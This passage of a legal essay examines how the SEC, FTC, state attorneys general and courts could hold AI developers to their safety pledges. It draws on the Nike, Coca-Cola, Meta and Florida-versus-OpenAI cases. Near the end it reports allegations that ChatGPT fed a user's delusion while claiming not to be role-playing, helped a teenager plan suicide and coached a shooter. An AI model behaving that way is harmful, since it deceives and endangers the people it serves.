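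The SEC does not always need to prove scienter. It charged Presto under a part of the Securities Act that requires only negligence and that most courts do not let private investors use. The SEC could therefore act over a careless safety claim in some cases where shareholders suing under Rule 10b-5 would fail.

Some later cases have had little to do with actual AI. In December 2025, the SEC sued several online investment clubs, including one called AI Wealth, alleging that they used supposedly AI-generated tips to draw people onto fake cryptocurrency trading platforms.

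### Why so few cases concern safety

In nearly all of these cases, an investigator could check the central claim without settling a difficult scientific question. In Nate's case, the investigator had to find out whether contractors were completing the purchases. Many safety pledges, such as a promise that outside experts will test each model before release, are just as easy to check from a company's records. A claim that a model's safeguards are adequate is harder to check.

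The FTC's (2025) summary of its AI work makes its record on safety look stronger than it is. The agency says it has required companies to substantiate claims about "AI safety" and names ten companies in a footnote. But its cases against those companies, which include the alcohol delivery service Drizly and the therapy service BetterHelp, were mainly about data security and privacy. A better example elsewhere in the summary is NGL Labs, which ran an anonymous messaging app popular with teenagers. NGL allegedly made false claims that its AI moderation filtered out cyberbullying, and the FTC banned it from offering such apps to anyone under 18.

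In *AI and the Risk of Consumer Harm*, a blog post of 3 January 2025, FTC staff wrote that "speculation about human extinction is well beyond the FTC's immediate concerns", and listed fraud, commercial surveillance, discrimination and impersonation as examples of the harms they were watching. They were describing the agency's priorities, not the limits of Section 5. A developer that falsely claimed to have tested whether its model could help make bioweapons would be misstating a present fact, even if the danger itself were speculative.

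In the same post, staff said that companies offering AI models need to assess and reduce potential harm before and during deployment. Their example was the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had failed to take reasonable steps to test the system's accuracy before using it or to monitor it afterwards. This approach can work without a broken promise, but it requires injuries to identifiable people, and skipping a test for catastrophic risk may never injure anyone. The post also came out seventeen days before a change of president, and staff posts do not bind the commissioners.

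### The proposed policy statement on accuracy

In December 2025, President Trump directed the FTC to explain how Section 5 applies to state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC proposed its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) in response on 1 July 2026. The statement extends deception law from what companies say about their products to how they design them.

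The FTC reasons that AI companies have told customers, expressly or by implication, that their systems aim for the "best output possible given technological and resource constraints", so customers expect an honest attempt at the right answer. In its view, a company deceives customers if it deliberately steers its system towards some other goal without telling them, whatever its motive. The FTC stressed "undisclosed ideological objectives" in its press release. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) describes the main example, a company that trains a model to correct what its developers see as "historical injustices" in factual answers.

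Mistakes that result from the technology's limits do not count as steering, but a company can still get into trouble for understating how often they occur. A company may also pursue other goals if it discloses them clearly. It cannot bury the disclosure in its terms of service, and more surprising goals require more prominent disclosure.

The FTC offers little evidence that companies are doing this. According to BCLP's *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE?* (2026), all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical. The exception is a conventional case about whether a conversational AI tool could replace human workers.

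The proposal could affect safety pledges in two opposite ways. The FTC cites Anthropic's claim that it trains its model Claude to be "safe, accurate, and secure". If the FTC can enforce "accurate" as a promise, it can presumably enforce "safe" too. But a safety measure can also be a form of steering. The FTC exempts limits imposed for cybersecurity and refusals to produce material that the First Amendment does not protect. It is less clear how the FTC would treat a developer whose model quietly gave vaguer answers about dangerous viruses, since much of that information is lawful to publish.

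### Objections to the proposal

Critics from different political traditions doubt that AI companies ever made the promise on which the FTC relies. Bilal Sayyed, a former head of the FTC's policy planning office, wrote one of the more favourable comments, *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), which the think tank TechFreedom hosts. He still treats slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" as puffery. He argues that the FTC's own 1983 policy requires evidence, such as consumer surveys, before it can read an unclear implied claim into an advertisement. The FTC cites a finding that, more than 90% of the time, users accept AI answers without checking them. Sayyed replies that this shows only that people rely on the answers, not what they believe about how companies train the models.

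The International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre generally wary of regulation, points to the companies' terms. OpenAI tells users that accuracy "will never reach 100%", and Anthropic warns that answers may contain material inaccuracies even when they look right. These warnings only partly answer the FTC, which objects to deliberate distortion rather than error, but they make it harder to infer a general promise of accuracy.

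Three digital rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. Their *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) relies mainly on the First Amendment. The groups argue that no neutral version of a language model exists for a developer to distort, because training one always involves choices about which answers to prefer. They compare the proposal to a federal agency telling newspapers that readers expect the truth, then requiring any paper with an undisclosed ideology to change its editing or print a prominent disclaimer. They also complain that the FTC is turning a rule about honest advertising into a rule about product design, when the usual remedy for a false claim is to stop making it.

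Sayyed agrees with the FTC that AI products are not exempt from Section 5, that a company's motive is irrelevant, that fine print cannot cure a misleading impression, and that deliberate steering differs from a hallucination. But he finds the exemptions inconsistent, because an undisclosed safety refusal steers a user away from her goal just as much as an answer that reflects an undisclosed political aim.

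Critics also reject the proposal's treatment of state law. The FTC suggests that Colorado's AI law could push companies to alter accurate outputs to avoid liability for discrimination, and that Section 5 would override a state law requiring deception. Sayyed replies that a company could obey both laws by changing its outputs and disclosing the change. ICLE and the three groups also find no real conflict, and a policy statement does not have the force of law anyway.

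These objections would not protect a developer that made a specific, false safety claim, because Sayyed, ICLE and the three groups all accept that the FTC can police false factual claims in marketing. The industry-wide promise of accuracy is open to challenge because the FTC has to infer it. The FTC would not need to infer a promise from a developer that wrote "outside experts test every model."

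The comment period closed on 31 July 2026. The FTC had not finalised the proposal by late August, and there is no sign that it has done so since.

### Would the FTC act on a safety pledge?

Ferguson told a Senate committee in April 2026 that the FTC should not become "the general all-purpose AI regulator", MLex reported. At the same hearing, he said the agency would use its existing powers against deceptive AI claims (Koenig 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*). The FTC could bring a case over a broken safety pledge without contradicting either position. Ferguson is also suspicious of the companies that make such pledges. In September, he questioned the sincerity of AI companies that ask for safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions to let them agree to limit development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

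The FTC is probably more likely to sue over a false claim about children's safety than one about bioweapons. It has been studying companion chatbots, and Ferguson has indicated that the results will inform its enforcement (Miller and Swift, 2026, *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*). That could change if the agency's open investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR uncovers records that contradict a public statement.

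The president now has much more control over such decisions. In March 2025, Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging the neglect or misconduct that the FTC Act required. Slaughter sued, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, which had upheld the same limits on removal after President Roosevelt dismissed an FTC commissioner. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court struck down those limits in her case, *Trump v. Slaughter*.

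Two days later, the remaining commissioners, both Republicans, voted 2–0 to propose the accuracy statement that Trump had ordered. Frankfurt Kurnit expects commissioners whom the president can fire at will to follow his priorities more closely, with less continuity between administrations. A president could therefore either push for enforcement of the September 2026 White House accord or block it. A later commission could still seek an order over a false statement that this one ignored, although claims for refunds generally expire after three years.

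Outsiders have almost no way to force the FTC to act. They can file complaints, but only the FTC can sue under Section 5. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce the law. In 2012, the privacy group EPIC asked a federal court to make the FTC enforce its consent order against Google. The judge dismissed the suit because decisions about enforcement belonged to the agency.

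The FTC also has limited jurisdiction over nonprofits, because the FTC Act covers only corporations that operate for their own profit or that of their members. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court let the agency regulate a nonprofit that brought substantial economic benefits to its members, dentists in business for themselves. ICLE notes that AI providers do not typically qualify for this nonprofit exemption. Anthropic is a for-profit company, and so is the business that sells ChatGPT, although a nonprofit foundation controls it.

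The nonprofit exemption matters more for outside evaluators. METR is a nonprofit, so the FTC might be unable to charge it with deception if it published a false assurance about a model. But a developer that repeated the assurance in its own marketing would be responsible for the claim.

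## Nike's labour claims and Coca-Cola's environmental claims

Most of the FTC's AI cases were about what a product could do, but safety pledges usually describe how a developer behaves. Companies accused of misdescribing their own behaviour often argue that they were contributing to a public debate or only expressing hopes. Nike made the first argument about its statements on factory conditions, and Coca-Cola relied mainly on the second for its statements on plastic waste. Both lost on appeal, although neither court decided whether the company had misled anyone.

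### What Nike said about its factories

From October 1996, American news reports carried allegations of abuse in the Chinese, Vietnamese and Indonesian factories that made Nike's shoes. Critics said that workers, most of them young women, earned less than the legal minimum wage, worked illegal amounts of overtime and handled toxic chemicals without proper protection. Subcontractors ran the factories, but Nike had accepted responsibility in 1993 for their compliance with local labour and safety laws.

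Nike replied in press releases, letters to newspapers, and letters to university presidents and athletic directors. *Kasky v. Nike, Inc* (Kennard, 2002), the California Supreme Court's opinion in the case that followed, lists the disputed claims. Nike had said that workers earned on average double the local minimum wage, received free meals and health care, and worked in factories that obeyed local safety laws. It had also paid a firm to send Andrew Young, a former US ambassador, to inspect factories, then bought full-page newspaper advertisements to publicise his favourable report. An AI developer does much the same when it pays an outside evaluator and advertises the good results.

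Marc Kasky, an activist in San Francisco, sued Nike in April 1998 under California's false advertising law and its Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He claimed no injury of his own and sued on behalf of the public. Proposition 64 has since stopped private plaintiffs from bringing such suits. According to The New York Times, he alleged six misrepresentations in nine communications, none of them a conventional product advertisement. The trial court and the first appeals court threw the case out because they thought Nike was taking part in a public debate. In May 2002, the California Supreme Court revived it by four votes to three.

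### Why the type of speech matters

The First Amendment gives commercial speech, such as advertising, less protection than other speech. A state can ban commercial speech that is false or misleading. To restrict other speech because of its content, the state must usually show that it has a compelling reason and has chosen the least restrictive means. Courts also protect some false statements about public issues, because people would be afraid to join a debate if every honest mistake could lead to a lawsuit.

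The outcome of a case about a safety pledge could depend on whether the court treats the pledge as commercial speech or as part of a public debate. Like Section 5, the UCL does not require proof that the company meant to deceive anyone, and that rule is constitutional for commercial speech. If the court treated the pledge as part of a public debate, the plaintiff would probably have to prove that the developer knew it was false or was reckless about the truth.

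Deliberate fraud has no protection in either category. In *Illinois v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003), the Supreme Court allowed Illinois to sue fundraisers who had allegedly lied to donors about how much of their money would reach a charity, even though asking for donations is fully protected speech.

### The California test and the dissents

Kennard gave three reasons for protecting commercial speech less. A company can check facts about its own business more easily than a journalist can, its interest in profit makes it less likely to fall silent, and governments have traditionally protected consumers from commercial harm. She then set out a test for consumer deception cases with three elements:

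- **Speaker:** someone who sells goods or services, or acts for a seller.
- **Audience:** actual or potential customers, or people likely to influence them, such as reporters and reviewers.
- **Content:** factual statements about the speaker's own products or operations, made to promote sales.

Nike's statements satisfied all three. Universities buy large amounts of sportswear, and one of Nike's letters to a newspaper had asked shoppers to remember that it was "the industry's leader in improving factory conditions". Nike could also find out what its subcontractors paid. The court gave full constitutional protection to Nike's opinions on globalisation and on how far American companies should be responsible for foreign factories, but did not extend it to false factual claims placed next to those opinions.

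It made no difference that Nike was answering its critics. Kennard cited a 1977 case in which a federal appeals court let the FTC act against an egg industry group that had denied there was scientific evidence linking eggs to heart disease. The group was responding to what the FTC called "anti-cholesterol attacks on eggs". An AI trade association that denied there was any evidence of a particular danger could face similar action.

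Justice Ming Chin, dissenting, objected that the majority had handicapped one side of the debate, because Nike's critics could accuse it of slavery with full First Amendment protection while Nike risked a lawsuit over any factual mistake. Justice Janice Rogers Brown, in a separate dissent, argued that Nike could not discuss overseas labour without discussing its own factories, so a court could not separate the company's facts from its opinions. She also warned that the test could cover almost everything a company says in public, because a company's reputation affects its sales and its value to a buyer.

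Brown's first argument may be even stronger for AI developers, since much of the evidence about AI risk comes from their own models. But protecting every statement on a controversial subject would give companies the most freedom to mislead customers on the subjects they care about most. The majority's distinction also seems workable in many cases, because a developer can argue about how dangerous AI is without making false claims about which tests it has run.

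### The Supreme Court's dismissal and the settlement

The US Supreme Court agreed to hear Nike's appeal but dismissed it in June 2003 without deciding the First Amendment question. Justice John Paul Stevens, concurring, thought that the California judgment was not yet final and that neither side had standing in federal court. He also thought the case raised new constitutional questions because Nike's statements were "a blending of commercial speech and debate on issues of public importance" (quoted in the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Nike v. Kasky*).

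Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, joined by Sandra Day O'Connor. He wanted to decide the case and indicated that Nike would probably win, partly because California had let someone who had suffered no harm bring the suit. That objection would be weaker against a suit by a state attorney general. Still, The New York Times reported that the concurring and dissenting opinions both treated Nike's statements as at least partly noncommercial. California courts still apply Kennard's test, but an AI developer that lost under it could ask the Supreme Court to reconsider the question.

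Nike settled that September by agreeing to pay $1.5 million over three years to the Fair Labor Association, a nonprofit that promotes international labour standards. The settlement did not resolve whether Nike had lied, as PR News' *Nike Inc and Kasky settle suit* pointed out.

The case did make Nike more reluctant to speak. The company said it would not release its 2002 corporate responsibility report and would limit its media appearances in California, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's *Nike settles controversial First Amendment case* (2003). In 2005 Nike published a new report and named more than 700 of its factories. But even a temporary silence would be harmful in AI, because outsiders learn much of what they know about a new model's dangers from the company that made it.

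### Three AI texts under the test

A product page is the easiest case because the seller is describing its product to buyers. Anthropic, for example, tells customers that it trains Claude to be "safe, accurate, and secure". A dispute over that claim would be about whether "safe" is specific enough to be false.

In *Serova v. Sony Music Entertainment*, California's Supreme Court unanimously held that a sales claim remains commercial speech even if the seller does not know whether it is true (Jenkins, 2022). Sony had advertised the vocals on a posthumous Michael Jackson album as Jackson's, although members of his family believed that an imitator sang three of the songs. The court rejected Sony's argument that it could not readily check. An AI developer might make a similar argument that nobody can yet measure how well a model's safeguards work.

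A published safety framework is harder to classify, because its main readers are probably regulators, researchers and the developer's own staff. Kennard wrote that an advertisement aimed mainly at consumers remains commercial if the company also hopes to influence investors or lawmakers. A framework may be aimed mainly at investors or lawmakers, and only secondarily at consumers. A plaintiff would want evidence that the developer used it to sell, for instance by linking to it from a product page or sending it to corporate customers. Since SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework, a developer could also argue that it was complying with the law rather than promoting its products.

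Even if a framework is partly commercial, a court would have to assess it sentence by sentence. "We test every new model before release" is a factual claim about the company's operations, while a passage on how much risk society should accept is an opinion and has full protection.

These laws are hardest to apply to a chief executive's essay. *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei published in January 2026, consists mostly of predictions and policy arguments. But he also wrote that Anthropic had been using classifiers (programs that screen a model's output) to block material on bioweapons, and that they made up close to 5% of the cost of running some models. Anthropic could easily check both claims, just as Nike could check its claims about wages. Its best defence would be that Amodei was warning the public rather than trying to sell Claude.

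*Serova* offers weak support for that defence. Jackson's estate had published an open letter to fans naming the experts who believed the vocals were his, and the trial court treated the letter as noncommercial speech. The plaintiff did not appeal that part of the ruling, so the higher courts never reviewed it. An enforcer would do better to look for the same claim in Anthropic's sales material.

### Coca-Cola's sustainability goals

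Coca-Cola had set goals, whereas Nike had mostly described present conditions, so Coca-Cola's case is closer to a developer's promises about future models. The company said it would make all its packaging recyclable by 2025 and use at least 50% recycled material by 2030. By 2030, it also planned to help collect and recycle a bottle or can for every one it sold. Other statements were much vaguer, such as a commitment to "creating a World Without Waste".

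Earth Island Institute, an environmental group, sued Coca-Cola in 2021 under the District of Columbia's consumer protection law, which lets public interest organisations sue on behalf of consumers. It alleged that the company produced 2.9 million metric tons of plastic waste a year and had no serious plan to produce less. The trial court dismissed the case in November 2022. It found that Coca-Cola's environmental statements were aspirational, that they did not concern particular goods or services, and that Earth Island could not combine scattered web pages, reports and tweets into one misleading impression. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Coca-Cola Must Once Again Face Sustainable Lawsuit* quotes the judge's view that courts cannot determine whether a company is "actually committed" to a world without waste.

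In *Earth Island Institute v. The Coca-Cola Company*, the District's highest court rejected all three reasons (Deahl 2024). It held that the law defines goods and services broadly enough to include how a company makes its packaging and what happens to that packaging afterwards. It also held that statements can mislead in combination, as long as consumers are likely to see them together and the plaintiff does not take them out of context.

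Deahl's answer on aspirations matters most for safety pledges. He cited *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* and applied its rule on insincere promises to corporate goals. He compared Coca-Cola to an obese husband who promises his wife to do what it takes to lose weight but never means to change his diet or exercise. She can fairly say that he misled her about his intentions. Earth Island will therefore have to show that Coca-Cola never seriously tried to reach its target, not just that it missed it.

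OpenAI made a comparable promise in July 2023, when it said that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI. In May 2024, *Fortune* reported that the team responsible for this research had never received close to that share, and OpenAI disbanded the team the same month. On Deahl's reasoning, a plaintiff would need to find out whether OpenAI had ever budgeted for the promise. OpenAI could reply that the four years do not end until July 2027.

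Earth Island argued that Coca-Cola's statements were material by citing a survey in which 47% of consumers wanted to buy from environmentally conscious retailers. A plaintiff suing an AI company would need similar evidence that consumers care about its safety research.

Deahl ruled only that Earth Island's claims were plausible enough to proceed. He accepted that consumers might dismiss talk of sustainability as "vacuous corporate jargon", but left that question for trial. The First Amendment did not block the suit, because Earth Island was challenging statements made to sell drinks. If Earth Island wins, the court will have to word any order so that Coca-Cola remains free to discuss public issues.

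The case went back to the trial court, which does not appear to have ruled on the merits since. In December 2024, Coca-Cola replaced its packaging goals with weaker ones. It now aims for 35% to 40% recycled material by 2035, and for 70% to 75% of the bottles and cans it sells to be collected. The change may narrow the lawsuit, because Earth Island asked for an injunction rather than damages and challenged only statements that Coca-Cola was still making.

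### Consumer suits that failed

Other courts have been less receptive to claims like Earth Island's. In *Bimbo Bakeries v. Sycamore* (2022), a federal appeals court overturned a jury's verdict against a company that had advertised bread as "local" in Utah but baked it in other states, because the court thought the word too indefinite to be true or false. That case was between competitors under a federal statute, and Deahl rejected its reasoning when applying the District's law, which expressly covers ambiguity, innuendo and omissions. A vague safety claim might therefore reach a jury in Washington but fail elsewhere.

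A company's failure to disclose something is harder to challenge than even a vague statement. In *Hodsdon v. Mars* (2018), a customer argued that Mars should have disclosed on its labels that child and slave labour might have contributed to its chocolate. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against him because the omission concerned neither a safety hazard nor a defect that affected the product's function. A customer could use the safety exception if an AI developer hid a danger to its own users, but the exception would help less if the danger was that someone else might use the model to make a weapon.

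The court decided *Barber v. Nestlé* (2015) on both a statute and the wording of an ethics code. Customers alleged that Nestlé's cat food contained fish caught with forced labour and that its packaging should have disclosed this. California already required large companies to describe on their websites what they were doing about slavery in their supply chains. The judge held that lawmakers had decided how much companies had to disclose, so the customers could not use consumer law to demand more. AI developers might make the same argument about SB 53, but it would excuse only omissions, not false statements.

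The customers also relied on Nestlé's supplier code, which prohibited forced labour. The judge thought no reasonable reader would take a list of requirements as a guarantee that every supplier obeyed them. Many safety frameworks similarly state internal rules, such as "our teams must complete testing before release". A statement that "our teams completed testing before release" is much easier to prove false because it reports that the teams followed the rule.

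In 2022, a federal judge in New York dismissed a customer's suit against Allbirds, a shoe company that advertised the carbon footprint of each pair. The customer complained that the calculation left out much of the environmental damage from raising sheep, but the judge reasoned that Allbirds had disclosed what the calculation covered and that the customer was really objecting to the method. By the same reasoning, a developer that says its model passed a weak safety test has a good defence if it describes the test accurately. Its defence would be much weaker if it said only that testing had shown the model to be safe.

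## New Mexico against Meta and nine states against OpenAI

Individual customers brought the failed suits against Mars, Nestlé and Allbirds, but state attorneys general enforce similar laws with much stronger powers. In March 2026, New Mexico won $375 million from Meta in a case over the company's public statements about child safety. Nine states have since sued OpenAI, accusing it of deceiving people about ChatGPT's safety.

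### What a state attorney general can do

A private plaintiff usually sees a company's internal documents only after suing and defeating a motion to dismiss. State attorneys general can generally demand documents and sworn answers before they decide whether to sue. This power is particularly useful against a false safety pledge, because the proof that a company skipped a test or ignored a warning is usually in its own files.

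An attorney general also doesn't have to show that the company's conduct injured the state. Florida sued OpenAI under its authority to enforce consumer law "in the public interest", according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026). OpenAI's terms of service send most disputes with American consumers to individual arbitration, but they don't bind the state because it never agreed to them.

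A subscriber who proves that a company deceived her might recover her subscription fee, while a state can collect a penalty for every wilful violation, up to $5,000 in New Mexico and $10,000 in Florida. In Florida a violation is wilful if the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, so carelessness can be enough. Both states can seek penalties for a first offence, whereas the FTC usually needs an earlier order.

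State enforcement depends on an attorney general who wants to bring the case and can afford to. Voters elect most attorneys general, and a suit against a large technology company can take years. States often bring in private firms, as Florida did with Keller Postman for its case against OpenAI.

### New Mexico's case against Meta

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023 after his investigators created a fake profile of a 13-year-old girl. Sexualised content and solicitations quickly flooded the account, according to The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026). At the time, Meta was telling the public that it worked hard to keep young people safe on Facebook and Instagram.

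The state's best evidence was an internal Meta estimate from 2021 that about 100,000 children a day received sexual harassment on its platforms, including pictures of adults' genitals. The estimate showed that Meta knew roughly how large the danger was, whereas investigators with a fake profile could show only that it existed.

AI developers may learn more from a related dispute over statistics. Meta's public reports gave the share of views that went to content breaking its rules, typically a small fraction of one percent. But an internal survey had found that 13% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. The states that sued Meta in federal court argued that the published figures misled parents. Both figures could be accurate, because the first is a share of views and the second is a share of users. An AI developer could create the same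 problem by advertising that its model refuses 99.9% of dangerous requests while knowing that a determined user can get an answer within an hour.

Meta first tried to have New Mexico's case dismissed under the First Amendment and Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. Judge Bryan Biedscheid let the case go ahead in 2024 but removed Mark Zuckerberg as a defendant. At trial, Meta's lawyers told jurors that the company openly discloses that some harmful material gets past its safeguards. This is a reasonable defence in principle, because a company that admits its filters are imperfect hasn't promised perfection, but the admission doesn't tell parents how much harmful material gets through.

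In March 2026, the jury found that Meta had committed 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act. It found that Meta had made misleading statements and taken unconscionable advantage of children's inexperience, so the penalty covered more than false statements. Some of Meta's assurances sound like puffery in isolation, but the jurors heard them alongside evidence of what Meta's staff knew and evidently took at least some as claims of fact.

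### How the $942 million breaks down

The newsletter Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) puts New Mexico's total at $942 million and calls the case the template for the later suits against OpenAI. The table uses the breakdown in ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026).

| Component | Legal basis | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Civil penalties (75,000 violations × $5,000) | Unfair Practices Act | $375 million |
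| Treatment | Public nuisance | $420 million |
| Screening and assessment | Public nuisance | $90 million |
| Prevention and awareness | Public nuisance | $33 million |
| Referrals and care coordination | Public nuisance | $15 million |
| Oversight and evaluation | Public nuisance | $9 million |
| **Total** | | **$942 million** |

Only the first row is a penalty under consumer protection law. The other $567 million comes from an August 2026 ruling in which Biedscheid found that Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with public health or safety. A state can win a nuisance claim without proving that anyone made a false statement, but it must show harm to the public. If a developer lied about testing its model for bioweapons risks and no attack followed, the state would have no public harm to remedy and could seek only consumer protection penalties.

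The size of the penalties depends largely on how the court counts violations, as it does for breaches of an FTC order. New Mexico's lawyers asked for penalties that could have exceeded $2 billion. One juror said the jury compromised on how many teenagers Meta's platforms had affected, then chose the maximum penalty for each violation.

Courts can also count communications instead of people. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading doctors and patients about the risks of its pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had imposed $1,250 for each brochure, web page visit or other communication counted. The appeals court struck out roughly $42 million for sales conversations because the state had not proved what the salespeople said.

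The maximum penalty for a safety pledge on a popular website depends heavily on how a court counts violations. If a Florida court found five sentences on OpenAI's site to be wilfully deceptive, the maximum would be $50,000 at one violation per sentence, or $10 billion at one violation for each of a million Florida users. New Mexico's count of 75,000 violations would produce a maximum of $750 million. A judge could reduce an extreme total, and the Constitution forbids excessive fines.

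Biedscheid's order also requires Meta to change its platforms in New Mexico. The changes run for five years, according to Sinkewicz (2026) in *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections*. Meta must make underage users easier to report and must try, within two years, to build a model that better identifies children under 13. But the judge refused to make Meta change its algorithms because he thought such an order might conflict with Section 230 and the First Amendment. Meta has said it will appeal.

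### Section 230 and a company's own promises

The main provision of Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. A parent therefore usually can't sue Instagram for failing to remove a stranger's message. A deception claim is different because it concerns what the company itself said.

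The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has made this distinction in several cases about broken safety promises. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), a woman's former boyfriend had posted fake profiles of her, and a Yahoo employee allegedly promised to have them removed. The court held that Section 230 barred her claim that Yahoo had been negligent in leaving the profiles up, but not her claim that it had broken its promise. In *Estate of Bride v. Yolo Technologies* (2024), the maker of an anonymous messaging app had told users it would unmask and ban anyone who sent harassing messages, but allegedly never did. The court let the misrepresentation claims proceed and dismissed the claims that the app's design was defective.

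A vague promise may not be enough to overcome Section 230. In *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), the same court held that the statute barred a claim based on a dating app's statement that it was designed to create a "safe and secure environment", because the statement was too general to count as a specific promise. The law draws a similar line between factual claims and puffery, so a platform that speaks only in generalities can benefit from both Section 230 and the puffery defense.

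Even when Section 230 does not block a deception claim, it can limit what a court orders. A judge can order a platform to stop falsely advertising its safety, but ordering it to change how it selects other people's posts comes much closer to treating the platform as the publisher of those posts. This was part of Biedscheid's concern about the algorithms.

### The multistate settlement with Meta

A larger case was already under way in federal court in Oakland, California, where dozens of states had sued Meta in October 2023. According to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), the states mainly alleged that Meta had misled the public about the dangers of its platforms, violating state consumer laws, and had collected data from children under 13, violating federal privacy law. Meta denied both allegations.

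The trial began on 18 August 2026. A week later, Instagram's chief executive, Adam Mosseri, faced questions about internal documents showing that Meta's lawyers had changed a report on teen safety. He denied that this was a cover-up, according to KTVU's *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B*. An AI developer's lawyers presumably review its safety reports too, and a state might use earlier drafts to show which warnings the lawyers removed.

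The parties announced a settlement the next day, before Mosseri could finish his testimony. California valued it at up to $17 billion over ten years, while *Meta Reaches $18B Settlement With States* (Ortutay, Chan and Huamani) reported up to $18 billion and 48 participating states. California's list of participants omits Texas, which may explain much of the difference. Even the higher figure averages $1.8 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue.

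Meta may pay considerably less than the full amount, which is due only if TikTok and YouTube make similar concessions, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement With 48 States Over Child-Safety Claims* (2026). Daily Journal's *Meta reaches $17B settlement over youth mental health harms* reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers largely supported the deal but questioned whether Meta would ever owe the extra payments that depend on those concessions. She entered the judgment the same day, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*. Because both sides had asked for the judgment, neither has an obvious basis for an appeal.

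The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the changes Meta agreed to make. For users under 18, they include:

- a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6am, which only a parent can lift (if other platforms accept similar terms, the limits tighten to one hour and 10pm to 7am)
- no notifications by default at night or during school hours
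- no counts of likes and no cosmetic surgery filters
- the option of a feed that an algorithm has not personalised
- a response within six hours to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content

Meta also has to hire an independent auditor, who can take concerns directly to the attorneys general. That should make it harder for a favourable report to hide a serious problem, as PwC's did at Facebook. The judgment bars Meta from making further false, misleading or deceptive statements about its safety features. A similar clause in a settlement with an AI developer would cover its future safety claims, and a judge could hold the developer in contempt if one were false.

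Meta agreed to the optional feed only weeks after Biedscheid had declined to order changes to its algorithms. A company can agree to terms that a court might be unable to impose, so the threat of a large penalty can achieve more than a judgment. New Mexico stayed out of the settlement because it had already won its own case, and Florida did so because its attorney general thought the terms were too weak.

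### Florida's complaint against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its complaint contains ten counts, including deception, unfair practices, negligence, defective design and public nuisance. The table lists the main representations it challenges.

| Alleged representation | Evidence Florida cites | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" (a LinkedIn post) | Researchers posing as teenagers got detailed plans for drug use and self-injury; the free version doesn't verify age; parents must choose to link accounts before they can receive alerts | "Helps" promises less than safety |
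| Safety is "core to our mission" | A departing safety leader, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | Close to an aspiration |
| ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing | OpenAI tested its GPT-4o model for one week, and its own staff later called the process "squeezed" | Florida quotes no advertisement that promised a particular test |
| Users get a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" (Altman, about GPT-5) | AI assistants made errors in about 45% of answers about news; courts fined lawyers who cited cases ChatGPT had invented | Arguably puffery; the news study also covered other companies' assistants |
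| ChatGPT has human characteristics | It uses emotional language and told one user, "No, I'm not role-playing", while encouraging his delusion that he had made a mathematical breakthrough | Most adults know that it is software |

Florida's best claim is probably the one in the first row. OpenAI aimed that statement at parents, so Florida can easily argue that it was material. The state can also test what happens when a teenager opens an account. "By default" implies that the protection works without a parent doing anything. The statement about testing is closer to a typical safety pledge, but Florida needs to identify what OpenAI promised.

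Florida also alleges that ChatGPT helped 16-year-old Adam Raine plan his suicide, and that it explained how to operate a pistol to the gunman in the 2025 Florida State University shooting minutes before he killed two people. These allegations support the negligence and nuisance claims more directly than the deception claim, which requires Florida to connect the danger to something OpenAI told consumers or should have told them.

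Florida relies mainly on second-hand evidence from news reports, published studies and other lawsuits, and does not identify any document that it obtained through a subpoena. Several of the studies concern AI chatbots in general. In one example, a chatbot encouraged a researcher posing as a troubled girl to take a trip into the woods, but Florida does not allege that the chatbot was ChatGPT.

Florida cites OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which warned that the model might give advice on committing crimes, as evidence that the company knew about the danger. OpenAI can reply that it had told the public. Parents are unlikely to read a technical report, so the warning may not correct a reassuring advertisement. But using the warning as evidence against OpenAI could make developers more reluctant to publish such warnings, as Nike became reluctant to publish its labour reports.

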